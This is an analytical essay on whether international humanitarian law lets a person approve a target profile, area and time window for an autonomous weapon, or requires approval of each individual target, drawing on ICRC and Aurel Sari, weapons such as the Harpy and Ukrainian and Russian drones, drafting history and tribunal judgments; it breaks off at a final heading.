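# Must a person assess each target? Human approval of individual targets and of target profiles in autonomous attacks

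## What does a person approve: a target or a target profile?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Even a landmine fits this definition, as does a ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles. A person chooses in advance a description of the kind of thing to hit, and the place and period in which the weapon will operate, but nobody picks the particular object it hits. The stored description is usually called a target profile.

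Lawyers and governments disagree about whether that choice is enough. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, has no rules specifically for autonomous weapons beyond treaties on particular types such as mines. The disagreement is therefore about how to read its general rules on attacks, most of which states wrote down in a 1977 treaty. Some read these rules as allowing profile approval, in which a person approves the profile, the area and the time window, and the weapon finds the individual targets. Others read them as requiring target-specific authorization, in which a person decides to attack a particular object or person.

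Two organisations have done much to frame the dispute. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a Geneva-based humanitarian body whose mandate includes promoting and strengthening IHL. Its readings of the law do not bind states, but states take them seriously. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out its current view. Article 36 is a much smaller non-profit based in the United Kingdom. According to its page *Who we are*, it works to reduce harm from weapons and had a leading role in the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. It is named after Article 36 of the 1977 treaty, which obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful to use.

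### How a sensor triggers a strike

*Target profiles*, a 2019 Article 36 discussion paper by Richard Moyes, describes how a weapon uses a target profile in three steps. A sensor produces data about the surroundings. Software compares the data with the target profile. If they match, the weapon applies force at that place and time, without a person looking at the sensor data first.

A pressure-activated mine goes through all three steps without a computer. The sensor is a plate, the "software" is a spring, and the profile amounts to "anything that presses down with more than 10 kilograms". In Moyes's illustration, an anti-vehicle mine has a higher threshold, 150 kilograms, and more explosive. Other weapons have profiles based on the heat-shape of a vehicle, the sound of a ship or a radar signature. A profile can also combine several conditions. *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and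 Sohrabi, 2021), a podcast from the same organisation, gives the example of an anti-missile system that requires a certain radar signature moving at a certain speed in a certain direction.

Moyes contrasts this with a rifle, an artillery shell or an ordinary aircraft bomb, which a commander uses to apply force to a "where and when". The commander believes that the target is at a certain spot and sends the shell there. The target can be anything, since the weapon needs no model of it. A weapon with a target profile applies force to a "what". The commander fixes the type of thing and leaves the exact place and moment open. Such a weapon appeals to militaries because it can hit things whose location nobody knows yet, or things that have not arrived yet, and it can do so faster than a person could.

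A target profile only approximates the targets a commander intends to strike. A pressure plate registers only weight, so a mine meant for soldiers also goes off under a farmer or a cow. Moyes gives the example of a commander who wants to strike armoured vehicles with a weapon whose profile is the heat of vehicle engines, which civilian cars also match. If the weapon strikes only once, its chance of hitting something military depends on how many civilian vehicles are around. With four armoured vehicles and thirty-six civilian ones, and an equal chance of encountering any of them first, the chance of a lawful hit is one in ten, even if every component works perfectly.

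A narrower profile matches fewer unintended objects, but it also misses real targets whose readings fall slightly outside it. In more advanced systems, people also set how confident the system must be in a match before the weapon strikes, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari describes in an article for the Lieber Institute, *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). So "approving the profile" covers several tasks. Designers usually build the profile, testers find out what else matches it, and the commander accepts the result for a particular operation. Moyes thinks the commander need not know the sensor values but does need to know everything that can be expected to trigger a strike, including things nobody wants to hit.

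In the podcast, Moyes calls a profile a "bundle of assumptions about the outside world", which helps explain why area and time matter so much. The assumption that anything with a hot engine is a tank may be safe in an empty desert for the next ten minutes, but it is very unsafe near a motorway, where cars have hot engines too.

### One operation, three versions

Suppose a commander wants to destroy the enemy's mobile air-defence vehicles, which carry radars and missiles and change position often. The commander has up to ten loitering munitions, which are small aircraft with warheads that can circle over an area and then dive on a target. Only the human decision changes between the versions below.

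In version A, a person picks one identified vehicle, say one that a reconnaissance drone has filmed parked beside a barn. The person knows which vehicle the munition will strike, where it is, what is next to it and roughly when the munition will arrive. The person does not know what will change during the flight, and may have misidentified the vehicle. Attacking a second vehicle requires a second decision. The munition may well use its own sensors to stay on course or to lock on to the chosen vehicle. That does not make it an autonomous weapon system under the ICRC's definition, because a person has selected the target.

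In version B, the munitions circle while software flags each object that looks like an air-defence vehicle, and none is attacked until a person looks at the image and approves. The person knows which object would be attacked, where it is now and what the camera shows around it. They don't know what lies outside the image, and may not know why the software flagged this object and not another. Legally this is still target-specific authorization. Sari's longer paper, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), distinguishes tools that inform a human decision from weapons that strike without one, and the ICRC also leaves such tools out of its position paper. But Sari notes too that automation can reduce the operator's role to mere confirmation, and it is not obvious that a person who approves every object the software flags is assessing anything.

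In version C, a person approves the vehicle profile, an area of 100 square kilometres and a window of two hours. Then the person activates the munitions, and from that moment they need no further human action to select and strike. The person knows the type of vehicle, the boundaries, how the profile performed in tests and whatever intelligence was available at activation. The list of unknowns is longer:

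- which vehicles the munitions will strike, and whether there are any in the area at all
- where in the area, and at what point in the two hours, each strike will fall
- how many of the ten munitions will find a match
- who or what will be close by when they do.

A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour crosses a ten-by-ten-kilometre square, an area of 100 square kilometres, in fifteen minutes. All the traffic in the area at the end of the window may therefore have arrived after the start.

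In version C, a person may be watching the munitions and may be able to call them off. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have such a supervisor. Version C still differs from version B, because the strike goes ahead if the person does nothing, whereas in version B it would not.

In versions A and B a person judges an object, whereas in version C a person judges a category, plus a forecast that everything matching it in that area, over those two hours, will be lawful to hit. This difference does not rank the versions from safe to dangerous, because a tired analyst in version A may send a munition at a milk tanker that a good profile would have ignored.

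### The rules on attacks

The most relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977. It defines "attacks" as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence, so a munition that strikes a radar vehicle is part of an attack.

Under the basic rule of distinction, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives*, this definition is also customary law, so it binds states that never joined the treaty,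 such as the United States.

The words "nature, location, purpose or use" matter for target profiles because an object can become a military objective, or stop being one, without looking any different. A tank is a military objective by nature. In the ICRC's examples, a hill may become one through its location, a bridge through the enemy's plan to cross it, and a hotel through the soldiers sleeping in it, and each can lose that status again. A civilian van is a military objective while an army uses it to carry troops and a civilian object again when it goes back to delivering bread, although its shape and engine heat are the same. If there is doubt about whether an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is contributing to military action, Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

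The air-defence vehicles in the example are military objectives by nature, so they are an easy case for profile approval. If version C is unlawful even against them, it's hard to see how it could be lawful against borrowed vans.

A second rule bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires. The word "specific" creates a difficulty for version C, because no one has specified a vehicle. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle would be indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes, or did not know what else might trigger them. It does not conclude that every use like version C is indiscriminate.

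Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. In version A the person can look at the barn and ask who is inside. The person in version C doesn't yet know where in the 100 square kilometres a vehicle will be, so they would have to consider every place it might be.

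Finally, Article 57 sets out the precautions an attacker must take to respect the other rules. Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military. Much of the dispute is about whether the wording of this duty of target verification refers to individual objects or can cover a class of them. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and refrain from launching an attack that they expect to be disproportionate. If it becomes apparent during the attack that the target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend it. "Feasible" means practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. This standard is demanding, but it does not require certainty.

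### Three answers to test

On the strictest view, a person must assess each target, so versions A and B can be lawful but version C is not, however good the profile. The organisation Article 36 comes fairly close to this view when it insists that a weapon should not go from one attack to the next without a distinct human legal decision for each. But it does not want to ban every weapon that relies on a target profile, and how much its demand rules out depends on how many strikes can count as one "attack". Sari mentions a few commentators who go further and regard autonomous weapons as incompatible with the law. Awkwardly, their view would also seem to condemn missile-defence systems that navies have relied on for decades without much legal protest.

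The ICRC takes another view, that approving the profile, the area and the time can be enough if the person can judge the results beforehand. At activation, the user must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, whatever triggers them and wherever and whenever they occur within the approved area and period. The ICRC thinks nobody can make that judgement without tight limits, so it wants new treaty rules that confine these weapons to military objectives by nature and to situations without civilians. On this view, version C might be lawful over a stretch of front line that civilians have left, but almost certainly not over a town.

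Sari defends a third answer, that the duty concerns each target but a machine may finish the check. In the Lieber Institute article, Sari points out that knowing mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. A person or a machine has to confirm that the object about to be struck is the one judged lawful to attack, a step Sari calls individuation. In version C this can't happen before activation, because there is no particular object to confirm yet. Sari therefore reads the duty of verification as applying to the individual vehicle, but still allows version C if the operator can anticipate how the munition will perform the check in flight and can account afterwards for how it did so. The law continues to bind the people who launched the munition.

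## In weapons already in use, what does the person decide and what does the weapon decide?

Armed forces already own weapons that strike by target profile, and the human role in them varies a good deal. It depends on who sets the profile, the area and the time window, who picks the individual object, and whether anyone can stop the strike. Picking a target and stopping a strike are separate powers. The crew of a ship's defence gun can switch it off but doesn't pick what it fires at. A drone pilot who marks a tank and then loses the radio link has picked the target but can no longer stop the strike.

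### Guns that shoot down missiles

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends a ship against missiles at short range. It entered service with the United States Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Once active, it searches the sky, evaluates threats, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without input from the operator, as Sari notes. Designers and operators set the target profile beforehand, which is in effect anything flying towards the ship on a threatening path. The crew decides when to switch the gun on. The area it covers depends on its range and moves with the ship.

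The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on a meeting of government and independent experts, describes the human role more fully for a land-based version, the Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM), which protects military bases. Its computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out the zones in which the gun may fire. Rounds that miss destroy themselves, which lowers the risk to people below. A commander decides when to activate the system, oversees it and can deactivate it at any time.

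The off switch probably gives less protection than it seems to. When participants at the meeting asked whether a person had time to intervene at such speeds, the speaker answered that the system ran only for limited periods. The report mentions operators deactivating such weapons "following a malfunction or an unintended attack", so a supervisor may prevent a second mistake more often than the first. Another speaker put the Israeli Iron Dome, which fires interceptor missiles at rockets, at almost 90 per cent effectiveness, but said that it had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats. The speaker on the C-RAM knew of no reported civilian harm from that system in eleven years. The target profile partly explains this, since few civilian objects fly at a military base on the path of a mortar bomb.

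Armoured vehicles carry smaller systems that work on the same principle. The Israeli Trophy uses radar to detect an incoming rocket-propelled grenade, calculates whether it will hit the vehicle, and if so fires small metal balls at it. Crews normally leave Trophy on for a whole journey, so it can be active for hours and wherever the vehicle drives, which may include a street with people in it.

### The Harpy and the anti-radiation missile

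The Harpy, built by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition for destroying air-defence radars. Its use comes very close to version C of the air-defence example, profile approval. Before launch, people load a library of hostile radar signals and program the area where the Harpy will circle. It flies there, scans for emissions, compares each one with the library and dives on a match. Its users don't need to know where any radar is when they launch it. One analyst whom Sari cites says it can search for two and a half hours.

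No person confirms the strike. In the accounts Sari draws on, the only way to stop it is automatic, with the Harpy breaking off the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. The enemy radar crew can therefore stop the strike and save themselves by switching off the radar. This does not protect a family living next to a radar that stays on, because the Harpy checks the signal and not the surroundings.

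On the other hand, the Harpy's target profile is a much better indicator of a military objective than engine heat is. A hostile air-defence radar emits its signal while doing what makes it a military objective. This is one reason Sari thinks the Harpy takes over only a modest share of the check on the target.

An anti-radiation missile such as the American HARM also homes in on radar emissions, but the crew has usually found a particular radar before firing, and the missile has only a short flight to it. The seeker makes the hit more accurate but doesn't choose between radars. If two radars of the same type are a few kilometres apart, both are valid targets for the Harpy. If a crew fires a HARM at one of them and it hits the other, that is an error, even if the other radar is a lawful target.

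The difference depends on how the crew uses the weapon, though, rather than on its hardware. Sari points out that a crew can widen the release settings so that a missile's seeker may select any member of a target class within a search area. The missile then works much like the Harpy. The ICRC report of 2016 also lists anti-ship and air-to-surface missiles that fly to a set location and then use sensors and stored signatures to determine their target. The crew has picked the target if it has seen one warship at that location, but has approved a profile if it only expects warships to be nearby.

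### The SPICE-250 and the question of a second target

The SPICE-250 is a precision-guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael. It has an electro-optical sensor (essentially a camera) and software trained before the strike to recognize a type of target. In standard use, the pilot selects the target type during the flight and assigns a particular target to each bomb. Near the target, the software uses the camera image to recognize it and steers the bomb in, with or without a person supervising. A person has picked the object, so this is close to version A.

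But the bomb may not find its assigned target when it arrives, because the vehicle has driven off or smoke hides it. According to Sari, Rafael's position in 2019 was that the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may then hit something else. The company also said that it might add automatic selection of a secondary target in a later upgrade. The SPICE-250 locks on to what a person chose if the rules forbid substitutes, but it can find its own target if the rules allow them and the software supports it. Militaries seldom publish their rules of engagement, so an outsider who knows every technical detail of the bomb may still not know whether it is allowed to find its own target.

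Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery, ranks what it finds and distributes its attack among the targets. This case is hypothetical, not a documented use of the SPICE-250, but it shows a weakness of camera-based profiles, which rely on learned visual features as proxies for whatever makes the object a lawful target.

### Shells that look for vehicles

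Sensor-fused munitions are artillery shells or mortar rounds that search for a target at the end of their flight. The ICRC report's examples are the Swedish-French BONUS and the German SMArt, both 155-millimetre shells, and the Swedish STRIX mortar round. The gun crew chooses the target area and the moment of firing. Sensors in the munition then detect a vehicle there and trigger the attack. The manufacturer has largely set the target profile in advance. No person chooses between two tanks standing side by side, and nobody can call back a shell once it is fired.

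These munitions search only the ground below them, and only while they descend. Partly for this reason, people disagree about whether they are autonomous weapons. The ICRC counts them as autonomous because the user does not choose which vehicle they hit. Others call some of them semi-autonomous because a person has sent them to a specific target area. The US Department of Defense uses that term for weapons meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A crew that fires at a tank column it can see on a drone feed has arguably selected a group, but it's much harder to say this of a crew that fires at a wood because tanks often hide in woods.

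### Mines

People who lay a mine know exactly where it will explode, unlike users of a Harpy, but they leave the time almost entirely open. The manufacturer has usually fixed the target profile, and any person or object that matches it sets off the mine. In most cases, the only way to prevent this is to clear the mine first.

Some sea mines are more selective. The American Mk 60 CAPTOR, which is no longer in service, waited on a tether above the seabed, compared the sounds it detected with stored submarine signatures and released a torpedo if they matched. A speaker at the ICRC meeting explained that mines of this kind allow no communication after laying, so nobody can update the signatures or cancel an attack. Some shut down after a set number of weeks, and others stay active until the battery runs out. The speaker said that states reduce the danger by telling other states where the mines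 are, and that well-developed libraries of ship sounds help keep civilian vessels safe.

Sari does not think that an ordinary mine selects a target, because it reacts to whatever touches or approaches it without making any comparison. The ICRC nevertheless treats mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The difference between a mine and a weapon that selects targets can be small, since the CAPTOR mine checked sounds against a library much as the Harpy checks radar signals. Landmines also provide the main warning from existing practice. The ICRC says that militaries used mines with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, and the harm led states to adopt treaties that restrict or ban them.

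### Drones in Ukraine that follow a person's choice

In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, often in the last moments before impact. Drone makers have responded with software that can finish an attack without the pilot. Most of the well-described cases use lock-on, in which a person chooses the object and the software keeps the drone pointed at it.

UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* relays an August 2026 Business Insider interview in which Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, explained this "target lock". The pilot identifies a target and marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software. The software then corrects the drone's course as the target moves, even if the link to the pilot drops. One drone with this function, the Hornet, communicates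 through a Starlink satellite terminal and can lose the connection in a steep dive even without jamming. Ukrainian companies also sell the function as an add-on. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* describes one such module, the TFL-1. The operator selects the target, and machine vision then starts to track it.

VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a single attack. A reconnaissance drone had seen signs of a Russian drone team moving into abandoned warehouses near the border village of Borysivka. Two pilots attacked with ordinary drones and failed because of jamming. A third crew then flew a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter with more autonomous software. The navigator compared the camera image with a digital map and confirmed the warehouse. The pilot then locked on and flipped a switch. The Bumblebee dived, lost contact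 with the crew near the ground and hit the outer wall. According to the manufacturer, Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025.

The crew in this story chose one building, so the attack had target-specific authorization, even though nobody could have called it off at the end. If a civilian had walked up to the warehouse during the last seconds of the dive, the crew would not have seen them, and the software could not have reconsidered the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes machine-vision drones that store an image of a target and follow it but cannot tell targets apart independently.

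### Drones that may have found their own targets

Other reports are harder to classify. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks to places near Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine said that drones which lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected the targets. It is unclear from public accounts whether planners had assigned each drone a particular parked bomber, which would make this lock-on with a delay, or the software accepted any aircraft on the route, which would make it a search. The Ukrainian defence ministry is equally vague about a drone called LITAVR, whose guidance it describes as identifying the target and steering to impact. "Identifying" may mean recognising the object that the pilot marked, or finding a target itself.

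Ukrainian drone swarms are another unclear case. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, writes that a person marks the area to attack and the drones then decide among themselves which one strikes and when. In a typical mission, a reconnaissance drone first maps a route to a Russian position and two drones with explosives follow. People therefore seem to know the position already, in which case the software chooses the drone and the timing but not the target. But the report also describes the person as marking an area, and it's unclear what the drones would do if they found two positions there.

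UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026) quotes an expert who says that the operator guides the drone to the target area, and the drone then searches for the target and identifies it independently. The expert considers full autonomy too risky over long distances, because a drone flying 200 kilometres alone may develop an error and endanger civilians or its own side.

Two reports from 2026 describe the least human involvement. In the first, ten Ukrainian drones near Chasiv Yar, a contested town in eastern Ukraine, reportedly cut their communications link around mid-2024, searched for targets with onboard software and killed Russian soldiers without anyone approving the strikes. The story became public only in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), its only source is one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy,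 and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field systems that can select and engage targets without human involvement. The article adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, which is hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's praise for the LITAVR.

Physical evidence supports the second report. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, and three civilians died. Ukrainian investigators concluded from the wreckage that operators had sent the drone towards the general area and that its software had then selected the precise target. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that the target was most likely the station's propane tanks, which the software had learned to recognise. In the debris of this and other drones from the region, the investigators found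 small commercial computers made by Nvidia and noted the lack of communication antennas. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) adds that the object-recognition software was unencrypted, so the investigators could read it. The accounts differ on how the people died; Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and its debris killed them.

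The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody could steer the drone or call it off at the end. They don't show who picked the target, because a drone with a stored picture of one particular petrol station would not need an antenna either. The readable software is better evidence, since it can show whether the drone was looking for a type of object or for one place. However, the role of the propane tanks is inferred, and the findings come from one side in the war. The drone was probably searching for a type of object. The evidence for this is much stronger than for the Chasiv Yar story, but it includes no proof that outsiders can check.

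Ukrainian military intelligence has also described a Russian drone called the V2U, which carries an Nvidia chip for autonomous flight and target selection and navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. This description is evidence of the drone's capabilities, but it does not establish what the drone did in any particular strike. The evidence is similarly limited in an older, much-cited case from Libya, where forces reportedly used Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions in 2020. A United Nations panel wrote that these munitions had a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari points out that even if this is true, it does not establish that the munitions carried out the whole process of developing and validating targets on board.

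Investigators will often find it hard to tell a lock-on drone from a searching drone, because both can have the same camera and computer and no radio link. They have to know what the crew saw and what it loaded, but a drone that flies without a link may leave no video feed or operator log.

### How well the ICRC's picture of normal practice holds up

According to the ICRC's position paper of March 2026, militaries typically direct autonomous weapons only at military objectives by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of these weapons only where there are no civilians, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. Many stay in one place, and almost all have a human supervisor. The ICRC names mines as the exception.

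The older weapons match the part about targets well, but the part about supervision less well. The ICRC counts both the Harpy and sensor-fused shells as autonomous weapons, but neither has a supervisor who could intervene as a Phalanx crew can. In 2016 the ICRC reported only that "some" existing weapons had real-time supervision, though that survey also covered missiles and torpedoes. "Almost all" may still be true if one counts installed systems, since at least thirty states own missile- and rocket-defence weapons.

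The ICRC's definition excludes lock-on drones, so they do not contradict the summary. But the summary therefore doesn't cover one of the most common forms of autonomy in the war in Ukraine, in which nobody can intervene once the drone loses its link.

The Zaporizhzhia strike came four months after the paper. If the investigators are right, it differs from the summary on every important point. A petrol station is not a military objective by nature, although it can become one if an army fuels its vehicles there. Civilians were present, and nobody could intervene. The drones at Chasiv Yar, if the story is true, attacked people and had cut their own link.

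Two such cases do not disprove a claim about what militaries typically do, and most observers still describe searching drones as rare. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets independently from start to finish. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reported much the same from more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts, although one developer said that both sides had the capability but were not using it widely. In August 2026 Zhluktenko still described the systems on the battlefield as largely having a human in the loop. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), published that month by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, said that autonomous weapons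 were now being deployed in Ukraine. Both statements can be true if only a small number of such weapons are in use there.

The recent cases undermine the idea that past restraint will continue by itself. A ship's gun can only fire at what comes near the ship, whereas a cheap drone goes wherever someone sends it, and changing what it looks for may take only new software. In 2016 the ICRC wrote that sentry guns in South Korea and Israel could detect people but needed a person's permission to fire, and warned that a software upgrade might be enough to remove that step. A speaker at a meeting that year said that swarms had no real-world applications yet. The position paper now lists swarms, wider types of targets and offensive loitering munitions among the trends that could erode existing limits.

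The table sets the weapons side by side. The entry for the Zaporizhzhia drone follows the Ukrainian investigators' account.

| Weapon | Who sets the profile | Who sets the area and time | Who or what picks the object | Can anyone stop the strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, C-RAM | Designers and operators | The crew switches it on; the gun's range limits the area | The weapon | Yes, though perhaps too late for the first shot |
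| Harpy | People who load the signal library | Users program the area; endurance limits the time | The weapon | No known human step after launch; it aborts if the radar goes silent |
| HARM fired at a chosen radar | The crew identifies one radar | The crew, within a short flight | The crew | Not after launch |
| SPICE-250 in standard use | Rafael's software and the pilot, who selects the type | The pilot | The pilot; user policy settles whether it may hit a substitute | Only if a person supervises the approach |
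| Sensor-fused shell | Mostly the manufacturer | The gun crew; the search ends when the round lands | The munition | No |
| Mine | Mostly the manufacturer | The people who lay it choose the place; the time is often open | Whoever or whatever triggers it | Usually only by clearing it first |
| Ukrainian lock-on drone | The pilot marks one object | The pilot | The pilot | Only while the link holds |
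| Ukrainian swarm | Unclear | A person marks the area | Unclear; the drones settle which one strikes and when | Unclear |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | Developers, through training images | Operators send it to a general area | The drone's software | No |

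## Does the duty to verify apply to each object or to a class of objects?

Someone who launches a Harpy has checked a type of target but has often never seen the radar it will hit. Whether that is enough depends first on whether Article 57 requires an attacker to verify a class of objects, such as hostile air-defence radars, or the particular radar. The user can fulfil a duty to verify the class before launch, but a duty to verify the particular radar is still partly unfulfilled when the weapon takes off.

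### The wording of the treaty

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), attackers must do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military objectives, that they are neither civilian nor under special protection, and that nothing else in the Protocol prohibits attacking "them". Sari reads this as a duty to check the particular objectives about to be hit, rather than a type of objective. The neighbouring rules on doubt support this reading because they concern an individual person or object whose status is unclear.

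The grammar supports Sari's case but doesn't prove it. A shop that has to verify that "the eggs to be sold" are fresh may test a few from each box without misreading the sentence. A plural noun can refer to a set whose members nobody has listed yet.

A second phrase counts more strongly against checking by type. Article 57 takes its definition of a military objective from Article 52(2), under which destroying the object must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Those circumstances can differ between vehicles of the same type. If the attacker's troops have captured an enemy air-defence vehicle and are towing it home, it still matches the profile and is still military equipment, but destroying it would gain the attacker nothing. Sari cites a remark by the Dutch jurist Frits Kalshoven that this phrase effectively stops commanders from "relying exclusively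 on abstract categorisations". The word "exclusively" matters because commanders can still give weight to the category, which is nearly enough to establish that a tank is a military objective but does little to establish that a van is one.

The third phrase is in Article 51(4)(a), which treats an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at "a specific military objective". Lawyers disagree about this phrase more than the others, although its singular noun and the adjective "specific" seem to give the strongest support for the view that each target counts separately.

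### What the drafters had in mind

The ICRC wrote the early drafts of these rules, including the *Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1957), which never became a treaty. Under Article 7, an object could be a military objective only if it belonged to a category of generally acknowledged military importance. Even then, it was not a military objective if destroying it offered no military advantage in the circumstances. Article 8 required the person ordering or launching an attack to make sure that "the objective, or objectives, to be attacked" were military objectives and were "duly identified". The phrase "the objective, or objectives" is hard to read as a reference to a class.

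The ICRC's *Draft additional protocols* (1973), the text with commentary from which governments negotiated the 1977 treaty, offered two versions of the duty. In one, those who plan or decide upon an attack "shall ensure" that the objectives are duly identified as military objectives. In the other, they take "all reasonable steps to ensure" it. The commentary lists ways to identify a military objective, including scouts, aerial reconnaissance, radar, satellites and infra-red sensors. This list is good evidence that the drafters meant the duty to apply to each object, since commanders send scouts to find out whether a particular object is a howitzer, not whether howitzers are military equipment.

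Sari cites the 1973 commentary for the statement that identification is required "in a given case", but this drafting evidence is weaker than it looks. In the commentary, those words belong to a narrower sentence urging parties not to attack if they know nothing about whether a military objective exists or where it is. The commentary's reason is that nobody can claim to spare civilians while shooting at random. The sentence is therefore about blind fire and does not specify how closely an attacker must identify each target.

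How this sentence applies to version C of the air-defence example, in which ten munitions search 100 square kilometres for two hours, depends on what the commander knows at launch. A commander with intelligence that an air-defence battery is operating in the area has some information that a target exists and knows roughly where it is. A commander who sends the munitions out only in case something is there has neither, and would have to argue that what the munitions detect in flight is enough information.

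The final treaty omits the words "duly identified", and the records that Sari cites suggest that this was because states found the duty too strict. The United Kingdom objected that "shall ensure" implied an absolute obligation, which it thought unrealistic, and Belgium wanted an obligation to make an effort rather than to achieve a result. Nothing in these records suggests that either state wanted to change what the attacker had to check. The records therefore don't support the argument that verifying a class is enough because states removed the demand to identify each target.

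### Manuals and judgments

National military manuals mostly describe verification as a check on a particular person or object. In Sari's account, Denmark's manual extends the duty to anything that can reveal more about the specific nature of the individual or object. The United States Department of Defense tells its forces to confirm that the person or object they are about to attack is the intended target. Norway requires an attacker to identify a person as a lawful target first, which in a planned operation includes locating "the right person". These passages were probably written with a soldier, a pilot or a targeting staff in mind. They show how states understand the duty in ordinary operations, but they do not address a weapon that receives a profile and finds matching targets itself.

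The court decisions have the same limitation, since all four that Sari relies on concern attacks in which people had chosen the target or the place. Some of the decisions are also more useful here than others.

*Strugar* (2005) arose from the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik by Yugoslav forces. The defence suggested that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The trial chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found no credible intelligence that supported treating the specific target as military. For a weapon with a target profile, this means that a strike is not justified merely because there may well be something military in the area. A commander in version C relies on more than that, because the munition strikes only if it detects a match. But if the profile is so loose that a match is weak evidence of what the object is, the commander's justification is close to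 the one that failed in *Strugar*.

In *Dragomir Milošević* (2009), about the siege of Sarajevo, the defence relied on the character of the zones where the attacks took place. The appeals chamber rejected this argument because judges had to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones case by case, and had to establish the status of the people targeted in specific incidents. So a commander cannot defend a strike by pointing out that the area was generally military. Similarly, limiting approval of a target profile to an area around a front line may reduce the number of civilian vehicles exposed to attack, but it does not make the remaining ones lawful targets.

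In *Karadžić* (2019), the appeals chamber tested the attacker's state of mind by asking whether someone in the attacker's position, with the same knowledge, could reasonably have thought that the enemy was using the object in a way that effectively helped its military action. This test poses a problem for version C, because the person who activates the munitions doesn't know the particular object exists and so has no belief about it. They believe only that whatever the munitions strike will be an air-defence vehicle. The judges had no reason to consider whether such a general belief would be enough, since no weapon in the case chose its own targets.

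The Israeli Supreme Court set the most demanding standard in the *Targeted Killings* case (2006), which concerned attacks on civilians whom the army accused of taking a direct part in hostilities. The court allowed some of these attacks but required "information which has been most thoroughly verified" about the person's identity and activity. An army can only have such information about a particular individual. The case is therefore strong evidence against using profiles to target people whose status depends on what they do. It is much weaker evidence about profiles of radars, which have no civilian status that depends on conduct.

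Another reason for caution about all four judgments is that courts review incidents after they happen, so judges would discuss particular buildings and victims whichever reading of Article 57 were correct. The judgments are more useful as a guide to what a commander would have to explain afterwards. A court would probably ask what the munition hit and what grounds there were for treating *that object* as a lawful target. In version C, the commander would have to rely on the intelligence at launch, the test record of the profile and whatever the munition recorded before the strike. If it recorded nothing, the commander would have no evidence about the object itself.

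### Can a "specific military objective" be a class?

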